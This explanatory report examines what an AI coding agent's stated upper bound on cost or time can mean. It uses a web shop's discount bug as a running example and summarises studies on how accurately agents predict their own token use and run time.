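# Upper bounds on cost and time from AI agents that cannot plan every step

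## What does an agent promise when it states an upper bound?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps. In each step, it calls a tool, such as a file search or a web browser, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. The person or organisation that assigns the task is the principal. Principals usually pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, note that this pricing is commonly criticised because users learn the cost only when the task is over and pay even if the agent fails. Large firms have run into the first problem. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Cloud Costs Are Making Enterprise Budgets Harder to Predict* (2026), and Microsoft ended its licences for one coding agent after using up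 its allocation for the year.

An obvious remedy is to ask the agent beforehand for an upper bound, an amount that the cost or time of the task will not exceed. Suppose a small web shop's checkout charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. The owner asks a coding agent to fix the bug and, before it starts work, to state the most it will spend. The agent answers "$10". That answer could be any of several quite different promises, and what the owner can do with it depends on which one it is.

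### Why the agent has no full plan

A run is one attempt at a task, from start to stop. It takes place inside a harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, keeps its history and can stop it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

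The agent might begin by searching the shop's code for "discount". It may find one faulty function and need only five minutes. Or the function may be fine and the fault may lie in how another part of the program rounds prices, which the agent had no reason to open until then. It changes the rounding, runs the tests, and finds that it has broken gift cards. A list of steps written at the start would not have included gift cards. Agents do write plans, but they revise them as they work, and Codex has a tool for this called "update_plan".

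In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang contrast agents with workflows, in which a programmer sets the path in advance. An upper bound on a workflow's cost is the sum of the upper bounds on its steps, so five steps that each cost at most $1 cost at most $5 in total. They recommend agents for open-ended problems where it is "difficult or impossible to predict the required number of steps", so an agent's upper bound can't be calculated this way.

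Uncertainty about the number of steps creates even greater uncertainty about cost, because the model rereads its history at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt. Then the model reads 2,000*k* tokens at step *k*, and 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over a run of *n* steps. Ten steps require reading 110,000 tokens and twenty require 420,000, so a run twice as long costs nearly four times as much. Providers reduce this growth with caching, which reuses earlier computation on the unchanged part of the prompt. According to Bolin, computation then grows linearly rather than quadratically, as long as the cache works. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task differed up to thirtyfold in tokens.

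### Three meanings of "$10"

The owner could interpret the agent's answer as a predictive bound, meaning that nine in ten tasks like this one cost under $10. If this bug then costs $31, the agent has broken no promise, because the bound describes a group of tasks and allows for some that cost more. Only a record of many tasks can show the bound to be false, for instance if half of the next forty bugs cost more than $10. If tasks are independent and each has a 10% chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that at least one of ten tasks exceeds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The bound also depends on what counts as a task "like this one", since past runs can support a known failure rate only under assumptions about how new tasks resemble old ones.

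"$10" could instead be a cap: the run stops at $10, done or not. Commercial platforms offer this. Under Anthropic's *Session budgets*, a customer sets a dollar limit and the platform sends the model no new requests once the session's cost reaches it, apart from a small overshoot while the last request finishes. The session then sits idle, with its work preserved, until somebody raises or removes the limit. Now picture the shop's agent finding the rounding fault at $7, rewriting half of the checkout code, and stopping at $10 with the tests failing. It has kept the cap perfectly. The owner has paid $10 and the checkout still charges the wrong total. A cap of one cent would have been just as easy to keep. (An agent that merely writes "I will stop at $10" has stated an intention. It becomes a cap when the harness, or something else outside the model, does the stopping.)

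The owner probably wants a completion bound, such as "I will fix it, and for no more than $10." Unlike the other promises, this one needs a test of what counts as fixed and a rule for who pays if the money runs out before the problem is fixed.

Purchasing officials have long dealt with this question, and the US government's Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) distinguishes between the promises a contractor can make about price. FAR's *16.202-1 Description* defines a firm-fixed-price contract as one in which the price does not change with the contractor's costs and the contractor carries the full risk. If a job priced at $10 costs $31 to complete, the contractor can still keep the promise by losing $21. A model has no money to lose, so the company selling its work would have to absorb the loss. Anthropic mentions that some companies sell customer-support agents on such terms, charging only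 for successful resolutions. Doing this is harder for coding. Jiaxin Pei, one of Bai's co-authors, told Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, that agents' inability to predict their own token costs is "the fundamental bottleneck for result-based pricing".

The contract clause most similar to a cap is FAR's *52.232-20 Limitation of Cost* (1984). The contractor agrees to use its best efforts to finish within an estimated cost, and must give written notice when it expects its costs to pass 75% of the estimate within the next 60 days. Once costs reach the estimate, the contractor has no duty to continue and the government has no duty to pay more, unless the government raises the estimate. This is nearly the same as the paused session, but with an early warning.

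FAR's *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* distinguishes a completion form, where the contractor owes an end product, from a term form, where it owes a stated level of effort for a stated period. Officials are to prefer the completion form whenever they can define the work well enough to estimate a cost within which the contractor should finish. Even under this form, the government covers the contractor's costs. If the work cannot be finished within the estimate, the government may demand more effort for the same fee, but it has to increase the estimated cost. The rules reserve cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for work, such as research, where nobody knows how much effort is required. Fixing an undiagnosed bug looks more like that kind of work than like a routine purchase.

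People often blur these distinctions when they talk about costs, and did so before there were agents. Jørgensen, in *Communication of software cost estimates*, paid 42 software companies to estimate the effort for the same two projects, then asked how likely each thought it was that the real effort would exceed its estimate. For the more complex project, 36% of the companies put that chance above 80%, and only 13% put it at 40% or less. He also asked 423 developers what they had meant by "estimate" in tasks they had just completed. Of these, 37% meant the hours they would need if they met almost no problems, or no major ones; 9% meant an amount they were unlikely to exceed; and 22% could not say exactly or meant something else. So if the agent had replied "I estimate $10", the owner would be wrong to treat $10 as a ceiling.

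### Coverage, overrun and tightness

Suppose the agent has worked on ten bugs for the shop, at costs of $2, $2, $3, $3, $4, $4, $5, $6, $9 and $31. Coverage is the share of tasks whose actual cost or time stays within the bound, so a $10 bound has 90% coverage here. The $31 run is an overrun of $21. Tightness is how close the bound is to the task's actual cost or time. A $10 bound is tight for the $9 task, at about 1.1 times the cost, but it is five times the cost of a $2 task.

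| Bound stated for every task | Tasks within the bound | Unused allowance on those tasks | Total excess on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 7 of 10 | $12 | $31 |
| $10 | 9 of 10 | $52 | $21 |
| $35 | 10 of 10 | $281 | $0 |
| $1,000 | 10 of 10 | $9,931 | $0 |

The $1,000 bound is as safe as the $35 one, but it is useless to the owner, who already knew that a discount bug would not cost $1,000. Anyone who judged agents on coverage alone would reward that answer. Closeness alone is no better a measure, because an agent's figures can be very close to the actual costs and still fall below them half the time.

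*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies coverage by tightness. It asks agents in the middle of a task for a range, from *L* to *H*, that should contain the remaining cost *R*. A range that misses *R* scores zero. A range that contains it scores 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*, or zero if that is negative. With 1,000 tokens still to go, "900 to 1,100" scores 0.8 and "500 to 1,500" scores zero. This formula does not work for an upper bound alone, which is a range that starts at zero. Any such range that contains *R* is at least as wide as *R*, so it always scores zero. For upper bounds, the ratio of bound to cost, reported next to coverage, is easier to use.

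The same team showed that wide ranges can usually contain the true value even when their midpoints are far from it. They trained a small model to forecast its remaining tokens in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with a limit of 2,500 tokens per run. When the model learned from ranges 1,000 tokens wide, its forecasts contained the true number more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were off by 170% of that number. When it learned from ranges a tenth as wide as the number of tokens remaining, the midpoint error fell to 45%, but the forecasts contained the true number only 26% of the time.

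Coverage also doesn't measure whether the agent succeeds. Suppose that two of the nine cheaper runs in the shop failed to fix the bug. The coverage of the $10 bound is still 90%, but the agent fixed only seven bugs in ten for that money. An agent that gave up early on every task would have very high coverage. A cap also distorts coverage. If the harness stops every run at $10, coverage at $10 is 100% by construction and no longer measures how well the agent predicts its costs. It would help the owner to ask for separate numbers, such as "nine in ten such bugs cost under $10, I fix seven in ten for that, and the harness stops me at $15".

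### What the $10 has to include

So far "cost" has meant tokens. Lin and colleagues call this the internal budget, which covers the agent's own computation. They distinguish it from the external budget, which covers the money, time and stock that the agent's actions commit. In one of their test environments, an agent manages a warehouse for 24 simulated weeks under limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. These limits conflict. More stock brings in more revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing provides cash now but creates repayments later, so a single number cannot bound everything the agent commits.

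The shop can have the same trouble on a smaller scale. Say the agent rents a cloud machine at $3 an hour on Friday evening to reproduce the bug, finishes its work with $6 of tokens, and leaves the machine on. After 60 hours the rent is $180. Whether the agent kept to its $10 depends on what the $10 included. A session budget at Anthropic covers model tokens, web searches at $10 per thousand, and the session's running time at $0.08 an hour, but not a machine rented from another company. Stopping the run would not have helped either, because rents, orders and subscriptions can continue after the run and its token spending have ended.

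So a bound needs a unit and a list of what counts toward it. The settings in Docker's *Budget* let users set separate limits on dollars, tokens and working time for agents built with Docker's software. A run that crosses a limit stops with a message naming that limit.

### What the principal does with the number

The owner first has to decide whether to approve the task. A cap limits what she can lose, but she also needs some idea of the chance of success. If a working checkout is worth $40 to her and the agent fixes 70% of such bugs within a $10 cap, she expects $28 of value for at most $10 and should approve. If the agent fixed only 10%, she would expect $4 of value, and the $10 cap alone would not justify approval.

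An owner who reserves money against a bound needs to know its coverage, and the right level depends on how many tasks share the reserve. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, advises agencies to choose a level of confidence and fund a programme up to the matching point on its cost distribution. GAO's *Cost Contingency* sets no universal level, but it warns that funding every project at its 80th percentile can put the whole portfolio above its 95th, because the projects will not all go badly together. If the owner sets aside $10, the 90% bound, for each of her ten bugs, she ties up $100 for work that costs $69. If she sets aside the median, $4, she has $40 and runs short. Over many bugs she needs the average, which a 90% bound does not give her. If the tenth bug had cost $310 instead of $31, nine in ten would still have cost less than $10, but the total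 would have been $348.

To choose between agents, she needs bounds of the same kind, with the same coverage and the same list of costs. Based on the record above, a single agent could quote $4 for the next bug at 60% coverage, $10 at 90% or $35 at 100%. If one agent quotes $4 and another quotes $10, the first quote may be lower only because that agent uses a looser standard for its quotes. She also needs the agents' success rates, or she may pick the one that gives up soonest.

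A cap helps least with scheduling. Suppose the shop plans a sale for Friday and cannot run it with the discount bug in place. With a time limit of two hours, the owner knows when the agent will stop working, but not whether it will have fixed the bug. To announce the sale, she needs a completion bound on time, with the probability that the agent fixes such a bug, with tests passing, within two hours. If that probability is 70%, she can start the agent early enough in the week to leave a human programmer time to fix the bug if the agent fails.

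## How well can a task's token cost be predicted before the task starts?

To quote an upper bound on the token cost of the discount bug before starting work, the shop's agent has to predict how many rounds the bug will take and how much text each round will add to the history. A moderate error in either prediction will cause a large error in the predicted cost.

### How rereading magnifies errors

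If each round adds *a* tokens to the history and the model rereads all of it, *n* rounds read *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. This is because the first and last rounds together read (*n* + 1)*a* tokens, as do the second and second-last, and there are *n*/2 such pairs. At 2,000 tokens per round, an agent that expects 20 rounds but needs 30 will read 930,000 tokens instead of 420,000, or 2.2 times as many tokens for 1.5 times as many rounds.

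Real rounds vary in size, and *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule that allows for this. If the earlier part of a run lengthens the history by *g* tokens and the later part makes *n* calls to the model, the later part reads *n* × *g* more tokens than it would have without that growth. For example, if the shop's agent opens a 30,000-token log file and then makes 35 more calls, the file adds 1.05 million tokens of rereading. If it makes only five more calls, the file adds 150,000. An accurate forecast therefore has to predict both whether the agent will open the file and when.

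Caching keeps the computation growing only linearly, as Bolin noted, but the bill grows faster because providers charge for cached tokens every time the model reads them. The post *expensively quadratic*, by exe.dev, a company that makes a coding agent, gives Anthropic's price ratios. Writing a token to the cache costs 1.25 times as much as ordinary input, reading it back costs a tenth as much, and output costs five times as much. Ordinary input for Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million tokens. At those prices, excluding output, runs that add 2,000 tokens per round would cost the following.

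| Rounds | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Share of the cached cost due to rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420,000 | $2.10 | $0.44 | 43% |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | $8.20 | $1.28 | 61% |
| 80 | 6,480,000 | $32.40 | $4.16 | 76% |

Caching cuts the cost of the 40-round run to about a sixth, but going from 20 rounds to 40 still nearly triples the cost, and going from 40 to 80 more than triples it. In one conversation that cost $12.93, exe.dev found that cache reads made up 87% of the total by the end. The company also sampled 250 conversations and found that the length of the history alone doesn't determine the cost. Rereading costs far more when an agent reaches 100,000 tokens in 200 small steps than in 20 large ones.

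The share of the bill that goes to rereading depends on prices and on how the agent works. A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), cites an estimate of 59.5% for coding sessions. By contrast, Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output from the model Kimi K3 made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the bill. A token bound therefore doesn't convert into a dollar bound at a single price per token.

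### How much costs vary

Bai and colleagues measured the spread in token use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from GitHub projects, each with the project's code and tests to check a fix. They used eight models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model attempted every task four times in the same harness, for a total of 16,000 runs. On average, a run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code.

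Averaged over models and runs, the task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. On the same tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. When a model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

The twofold gap is an average over 500 tasks, while the thirtyfold gap mentioned earlier is the most extreme case in the data. The size of the gap also depends on the number of repeats, since ten runs are more likely than four to include an unusual one. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on each of two versions of 33 coding tasks. Within a group of ten runs, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. In the most extreme group they highlight, the runs ranged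 from 1.8 million to 14.3 million input tokens.

Smékal ran five SWE-bench tasks, repeating each combination of task, wording and effort setting fifteen times, and found a typical spread of ×1.34. This means that about two thirds of runs cost within a factor of 1.34 of the typical amount. This fits the other results well. If costs follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve) with that spread, the most expensive of four runs should typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times as much.

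The same distribution gives a rough minimum for the safety margin in a bound. Even if a task's typical cost were known exactly, the bound would have to be about 1.5 times that amount to cover 90% of runs. A thirtyfold gap would be practically impossible under this distribution, so the rare, very expensive runs must have some cause beyond ordinary scatter, perhaps an agent that settles on a wrong diagnosis and keeps working from it. Those runs are the most likely to exceed a bound, and a forecast based on typical runs cannot predict them.

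### What the expensive runs buy

Bai and colleagues tested whether more expensive runs were more successful, which would give the owner a reason to accept a high bound. They ranked the four runs of each task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second-cheapest, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens, accuracy fell at the higher costs.

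The expensive runs also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, so part of the extra cost came from repeated work. The models also tended to use more tokens on tasks they could not solve. There were 230 tasks that all eight models solved and 100 that all eight failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used under half a million more tokens on a failed task than on a solved one, but Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. The team thinks this is likely because the models cannot reliably detect when they are unable to solve a task, so they continue working on it.

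This doesn't prove that high spending causes failure, because an early wrong turn can make a run both longer and less likely to succeed. But if the owner raises her bound from $10 to $35 to allow for the occasional $31 run, she should not expect her chance of a fix to rise in proportion.

### Clues available in advance

The owner could ask a programmer which bugs look hard. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each task. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with the tokens the agents used and found a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 means that the two rankings agree about every pair of tasks and 0 means that they agree as often as they disagree. Among the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Among the tasks rated over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average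 task rated under 15 minutes.

The wording of the request also has some effect on cost. When Smékal cut a full specification down to a short user story, costs rose by 29.7% on average, but by 13% on one task and 115% on another. The effort setting, which the principal controls, made a bigger difference. Average spending rose from $0.12 per run at the lowest setting to $0.56 at the highest. When the prompt contained the finished fix and told the agent simply to apply it, runs cost between 5% and 19% as much as those with the full specification. Most of the money normally goes on finding out what to change and checking that it works, and nobody can list those steps beforehand.

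The choice of harness can nearly triple a task's average cost. *PLE* (2026), a test of hard engineering design tasks, ran Claude Opus 5.5 in several harnesses. The average cost per task was $12.53 in one and $35.15 in another, though their scores were similar (47.4% and 49.3%). Past costs are therefore a poor guide once the principal switches harness, even if the model stays the same.

The state of the code is a weaker predictor of token cost. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) scored code quality from 1 to 10, then had agents using three models review and repair 465 proposed code changes. Each extra point was associated with a 3.5% to 6.1% lower cost, which amounts to a difference of roughly 22% to 35% between a typical unhealthy change and a typical healthy one. Trivedi and Schmitt compared clean and messy versions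 of the same projects and found that agents used about 7% fewer input tokens on the clean ones. For individual tasks, the difference ranged from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more. Code quality therefore has a visible effect on the average over hundreds of runs, but knowing it barely narrows the bound on the cost of fixing one bug.

One could try to combine clues like these in a formula, as software managers have long done to estimate human labour. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes a formula that starts from size measures development teams already use, such as story points, and adjusts the token count for retries and the growing history. El-Ramly has not yet fitted the formula's constants to real projects, so it cannot produce a figure for the shop.

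### Asking the agent

Bai and colleagues used the same eight models and 500 tasks to test whether an agent can predict its own token use after looking at the code. They let each agent use its normal tools to search the repository, read files and run the existing tests, but told it not to attempt a fix. The agent had to divide the job into phases, such as debugging and verification, and report the input and output tokens it expected to use. The prompt included one worked example. Each model made three independent estimates per task.

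The correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39 at best, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A straight-line fit to even those predictions would account for only about 15% of the variation in actual tokens (0.39 squared). Most models predicted input tokens less well than output tokens. This is consistent with rereading, because the model writes each output token once but may read it again in every later round.

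All eight models underestimated token use. The bias was largest for input tokens, where the predictions stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions. The worked example may have caused this, because it ended in an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, well below the average of around 4 million that Trivedi and Schmitt give for these tasks. Bai and colleagues therefore removed the example and repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that still followed the instructions reliably without it. The underestimates got worse, and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21.

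Looking around before estimating also costs money. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on its estimate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 32%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 spent more than 200%. At that rate, an agent would spend over $14 to estimate the cost of a $7 fix. Despite the extra spending, these two models' estimates did not have the best correlations with actual costs.

### Why a correlation does not measure a bound

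A correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the actual costs, even if the predictions are all too low or too high. If the agent had forecast exactly half the true cost of each of the shop's ten bugs, from $1 for each $2 bug to $15.50 for the $31 one, the correlation would have been a perfect 1, but all ten forecasts would have failed as upper bounds. An agent that answered "$35" every time would have had 100% coverage, but its answers would not have shown which bugs were expensive.

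In this invented case, the owner could correct the forecasts by doubling them, and could estimate such a correction from past runs. This kind of correction can fix the forecasts' overall level, but it can't make them better at distinguishing tasks that use few tokens from tasks that use many. If the forecasts separate these tasks only weakly, the corrected bounds will have to be loose.

Weak forecasts can still help rank tasks by cost. If predictions and costs followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.39, the bug with the higher forecast would be the more expensive of two about 63% of the time. Token costs are more skewed than that, so the figure is only a rough guide. The owner might check the three highest-ranked bugs herself before approving them, or start with the ones that look cheap. Bai and colleagues suggest that providers could use such forecasts to warn users,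 or to ask for approval before a run that looks expensive. Ranking mistakes do little harm. If the agent ranks a $3 bug too high, the owner loses a minute checking it, whereas a bound that is too low can leave her without the money to finish. But the ranking must save more than it costs, and if each forecast costs 32% as much as the task, forecasting ten bugs costs as much as fixing about three.

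### Newer models and predictors trained on past runs

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with mostly newer models and added two forecasts to compare with the agent's own estimate. One is simply the median cost of past runs by the same model on the same kind of task. The other comes from a statistical model trained on past runs. Before a run starts, little information besides the task's description is available to this model, and the most informative feature was the length of the request. The team collected 11,712 runs on 240 tasks in four test sets. The table gives the average error, in thousands of tokens, of forecasts made before the start on their SWE-bench tasks.

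| Model doing the task | Median of past runs | Agent's own estimate | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 |

The agents' own estimates had errors 12% to 22% smaller than those of the past median, so inspecting the code gives a model some useful information. The trained predictor's errors were 8% to 32% smaller than the past median's. The median GPT-5.4 run used between 245,000 and 315,000 tokens, depending on the harness, so an average error of 144,000 tokens is around half of a typical run.

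Training on past runs had no overall advantage over asking the agent. Across all models and test sets, the trained predictor's error before the start was on average 2.2% larger than that of its best rival, and it was larger in 15 of 24 comparisons. This is a hard standard, because the best of the four rivals could be a different one each time. The trained predictor did do better than its rivals once a run was under way and it could forecast the remaining cost, which Lin and colleagues also ask agents to estimate. However, that forecast comes too late for a promise made at the start.

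The most useful part of the study for setting bounds is its test of predicted ranges. Ouyang and colleagues asked each agent for the 5th and 95th percentiles of its token use, which should enclose 90% of runs but enclosed 52.7%. The upper ends alone may have held more often, since some of the missed runs may have fallen below the range, but the underestimates that Bai's team found make misses above it more likely. The published scores imply that missed runs lay about 315,000 tokens outside the range on average, nearly the full width of a typical range. The trained predictor's ranges, which Ouyang's team had widened using a separate set of tasks, were about twice as wide as the agents' and enclosed 82.0% of runs, still short of 90%.

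So when an agent estimates the 95th percentile of its token cost before starting, the actual cost exceeds that estimate more than 5% of the time. The predictor trained on past runs comes closer to a 95% bound, mainly because its ranges are wider, since its average forecast is hardly any better than the agent's.

### Trying the task once

Smékal tried a more direct method, which was to run a new task once before predicting its cost. When he predicted the cost of each of his five tasks from the other four alone, the typical error was 161%, and the correlation with the cost of individual runs was 0.08, lower than almost every correlation in Bai's test. He then ran the new task once, with a full specification at the lowest effort setting, for about $0.11, and used the result to predict the task's cost with other wordings and at other settings. The typical error fell to 36% and the correlation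 rose to 0.72. Nine further trial runs only reduced the error to 25%.

Even with the trial run, he would have had to multiply his predictions by 1.9 to cover 90% of the settings. That multiplier applies to the average cost at each setting, and a bound on a single run would need to be higher because individual runs vary around that average. The figures come from only five tasks and one model, so they may not apply to other work.

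Forecasting cost from a trial run is also less useful for a job that only needs doing once. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the trial would usually have finished the job. If the shop's agent fixes the discount bug in a $0.11 trial, the owner no longer needs a forecast. The method makes more sense for recurring work, such as a weekly check of the shop's prices, or when a cheap first attempt has failed and the owner is deciding whether to pay for another at a higher setting.

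## Can agents say how long a task will take, and keep to a time they are given?

The shop can't start its Friday sale until the discount bug is fixed, so the owner also wants an upper bound on time. Bounding time has an added difficulty, because a model's output contains the same number of tokens on any computer, but the time it takes depends on how fast and how busy the provider's machines are and how long each tool runs.

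A model learns from its training how long tasks take people, and a prompt can include the current time, but the model has no internal clock and can't observe its own speed. That speed depends partly on the hardware and the provider. In an example from *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's network and 20 seconds on a home graphics card. Some providers also sell the same model at several speeds.

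Waiting for tools adds time but few tokens. If the shop's test suite takes six minutes and the agent runs it five times, half an hour passes while the model writes almost nothing. On other work, the model itself takes most of the time. *Your agents are not time aware*, a post with early results from the AgentTime project described below, reports that when coding agents rebuilt programs from their compiled versions, thinking and writing took more than 80% of the time. If the provider's machines ran at half speed, such a run would take nearly twice as long but use the same number of tokens.

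Agents have no internal clock, but they can check the time with a tool. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested how agents resume a conversation after a gap of days or months. Four agents called a clock tool in 93.5% of their responses when the user's message left out the date, and in 17.9% when the message included it. A fifth agent called it in only one of 42 responses to messages without a date. Checking a clock helps an agent notice that a deadline is near, but doesn't help it estimate how long a task will take.

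### Estimates for short tasks

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, such as fixing a faulty function, summarising a document or writing a haiku. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need, then did the task, which typically took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's estimates averaged 7.0 times the actual time and GPT-4o's averaged 4.4 times.

The study's headline result, that estimates are 4 to 7 times too long, applies only to these two models. The other two, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, are small open models whose median estimates were too short, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. Their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

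GPT-5 looked better at estimating time when its reasoning effort was higher. Its median estimate was 7.8 times too long at the lowest effort setting and 3.8 times too long at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra reasoning, which made the work take longer and so brought it closer to the human-scale times the model was already predicting.

The models also had to say which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finishes sooner. For example, FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's exercise labelled "easy", took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, labelled "trivial", took 20.3. GPT-5 got only two of the 11 pairs right, and GPT-4o got six. Any model that judges time by apparent difficulty will fail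 on pairs chosen this way, so GPT-5's score is evidence of how it guesses but a poor measure of how often it would be wrong in ordinary use. In four of the pairs, the two times also differed by less than a second.

Six more tasks required several steps and tools, such as building a web page or writing a set of tests. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds, after estimating that it would take 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o also overestimated its two shortest runs, by factors of 11 and 15. But its other four runs lasted about ten minutes each, and three of them exceeded its estimates, including one it had predicted would take about four minutes. This is a small sample from an old model, but it shows how an agent can overestimate most of its short tasks and still underestimate the long runs for which a bound matters.

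### Forecasts for longer work

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The tasks range from answering exam questions to rebuilding a program or training a small model. Each agent read a task and forecast how many minutes it would need. It then did the task in a separate session with no time limit, timed by a clock it could not access.

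The typical error in the table is the average factor (a geometric mean) by which a forecast missed in either direction. The last column follows from the third, because a forecast used as an upper bound fails whenever the task takes longer than forecast.

| Agent | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Failures if used as a bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8× | about 17% |
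| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9× | about 34% |
| Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6× | about 37% |

About two thirds of Astra's forecasts were too high, so they would still fail as upper bounds on about a third of tasks. Sol's forecasts would fail least often, despite being the least accurate, because Sol overestimated by a factor of about 3 on average, compared with 1.4 for Astra and 1.3 for Fable. Fable's forecasts were the most accurate and would fail most often.

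So an agent that overestimates on average can still overrun on many individual tasks. Suppose the shop's agent forecasts 15 minutes for each of ten bugs, but seven take 3 minutes each and three take 40. The forecasts total 150 minutes and the work takes 141, yet three of the bugs overrun by 25 minutes each. This doesn't matter if the owner only cares when all ten are done, but if she has promised a customer a fix within 15 minutes, she will break that promise three times in ten.

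If the forecast errors follow a lognormal distribution, the published averages imply that about one task in ten takes more than three times as long as Astra or Fable forecast. For Sol, one in ten takes more than about one and a half times as long. The owner could allow for such overruns by multiplying each agent's forecasts by a factor calibrated on its past runs.

On average, the forecasts did at least rise roughly in proportion to how long the tasks took. Earlier models did worse in a preliminary study, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast around an hour and a half for most of the programs they had to rebuild. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and its forecasts were about four times too high. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, but this was luck, since its forecasts were also much too high for the programs it rebuilt in under 25 minutes.

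More information about the task didn't consistently reduce forecasting errors either. In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Opus 5 and Sol the programs' documentation, and then a chance to try the programs out, before asking for a forecast. Sol's forecasts, which were already too long, grew longer.

### People err in the other direction

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to expect their own projects to go as planned, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took 55.5 days on average, and fewer than 30% of the students finished by the date they had given.

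The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could", which is about as close as one can get to asking a person for an upper bound. Only 48.7% finished by that date.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for doing the work and 3% about what might go wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers removed the bias by having students describe how their past experience could repeat itself on the new assignment. The share who finished by their predicted date rose from 29% to 60%, but the average error stayed at nearly two days. Predictions were now too late about as often as too early, so 40% of the students still missed their dates.

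The comparison with agents is rough. *Self-regulation of time* distinguishes predicting how many minutes a task will take from predicting the date it will be finished. Buehler's students predicted dates, so parties, illnesses and other courses could delay them. The agents in AgentTime predicted minutes and had nothing else to do. Researchers also disagree about whether people usually underestimate the minutes a task takes.

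### Why time and tokens might go wrong in opposite directions

Although agents can overestimate how long they will take, Bai and colleagues found that all eight of their models underestimated how many tokens they would use. One popular explanation for the overestimates of time, set out in the essay *Coding agents sense of time*, is that models learned durations from people's accounts of their own work. The essay describes how Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature and finished it in a day.

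Agents do adjust human durations when estimating their own, though. In a preliminary AgentTime study, Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. For rebuilding one large program, Fable predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a human. An agent's estimates may reflect that it is faster than a person but still understate the difference. *Your agents are not time aware* suggests that models underestimate how fast they generate text, which would make their estimates for themselves too long.

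Both errors can occur in the same run. Say the shop's agent forecasts ten steps of two minutes each, or 20 minutes in total. The run then takes 20 steps of 20 seconds each. It ends in under seven minutes, a third of the forecast, but the model has read nearly four times as many tokens as it would have in ten steps. Rereading the history at each step adds many tokens but, with caching, relatively little time.

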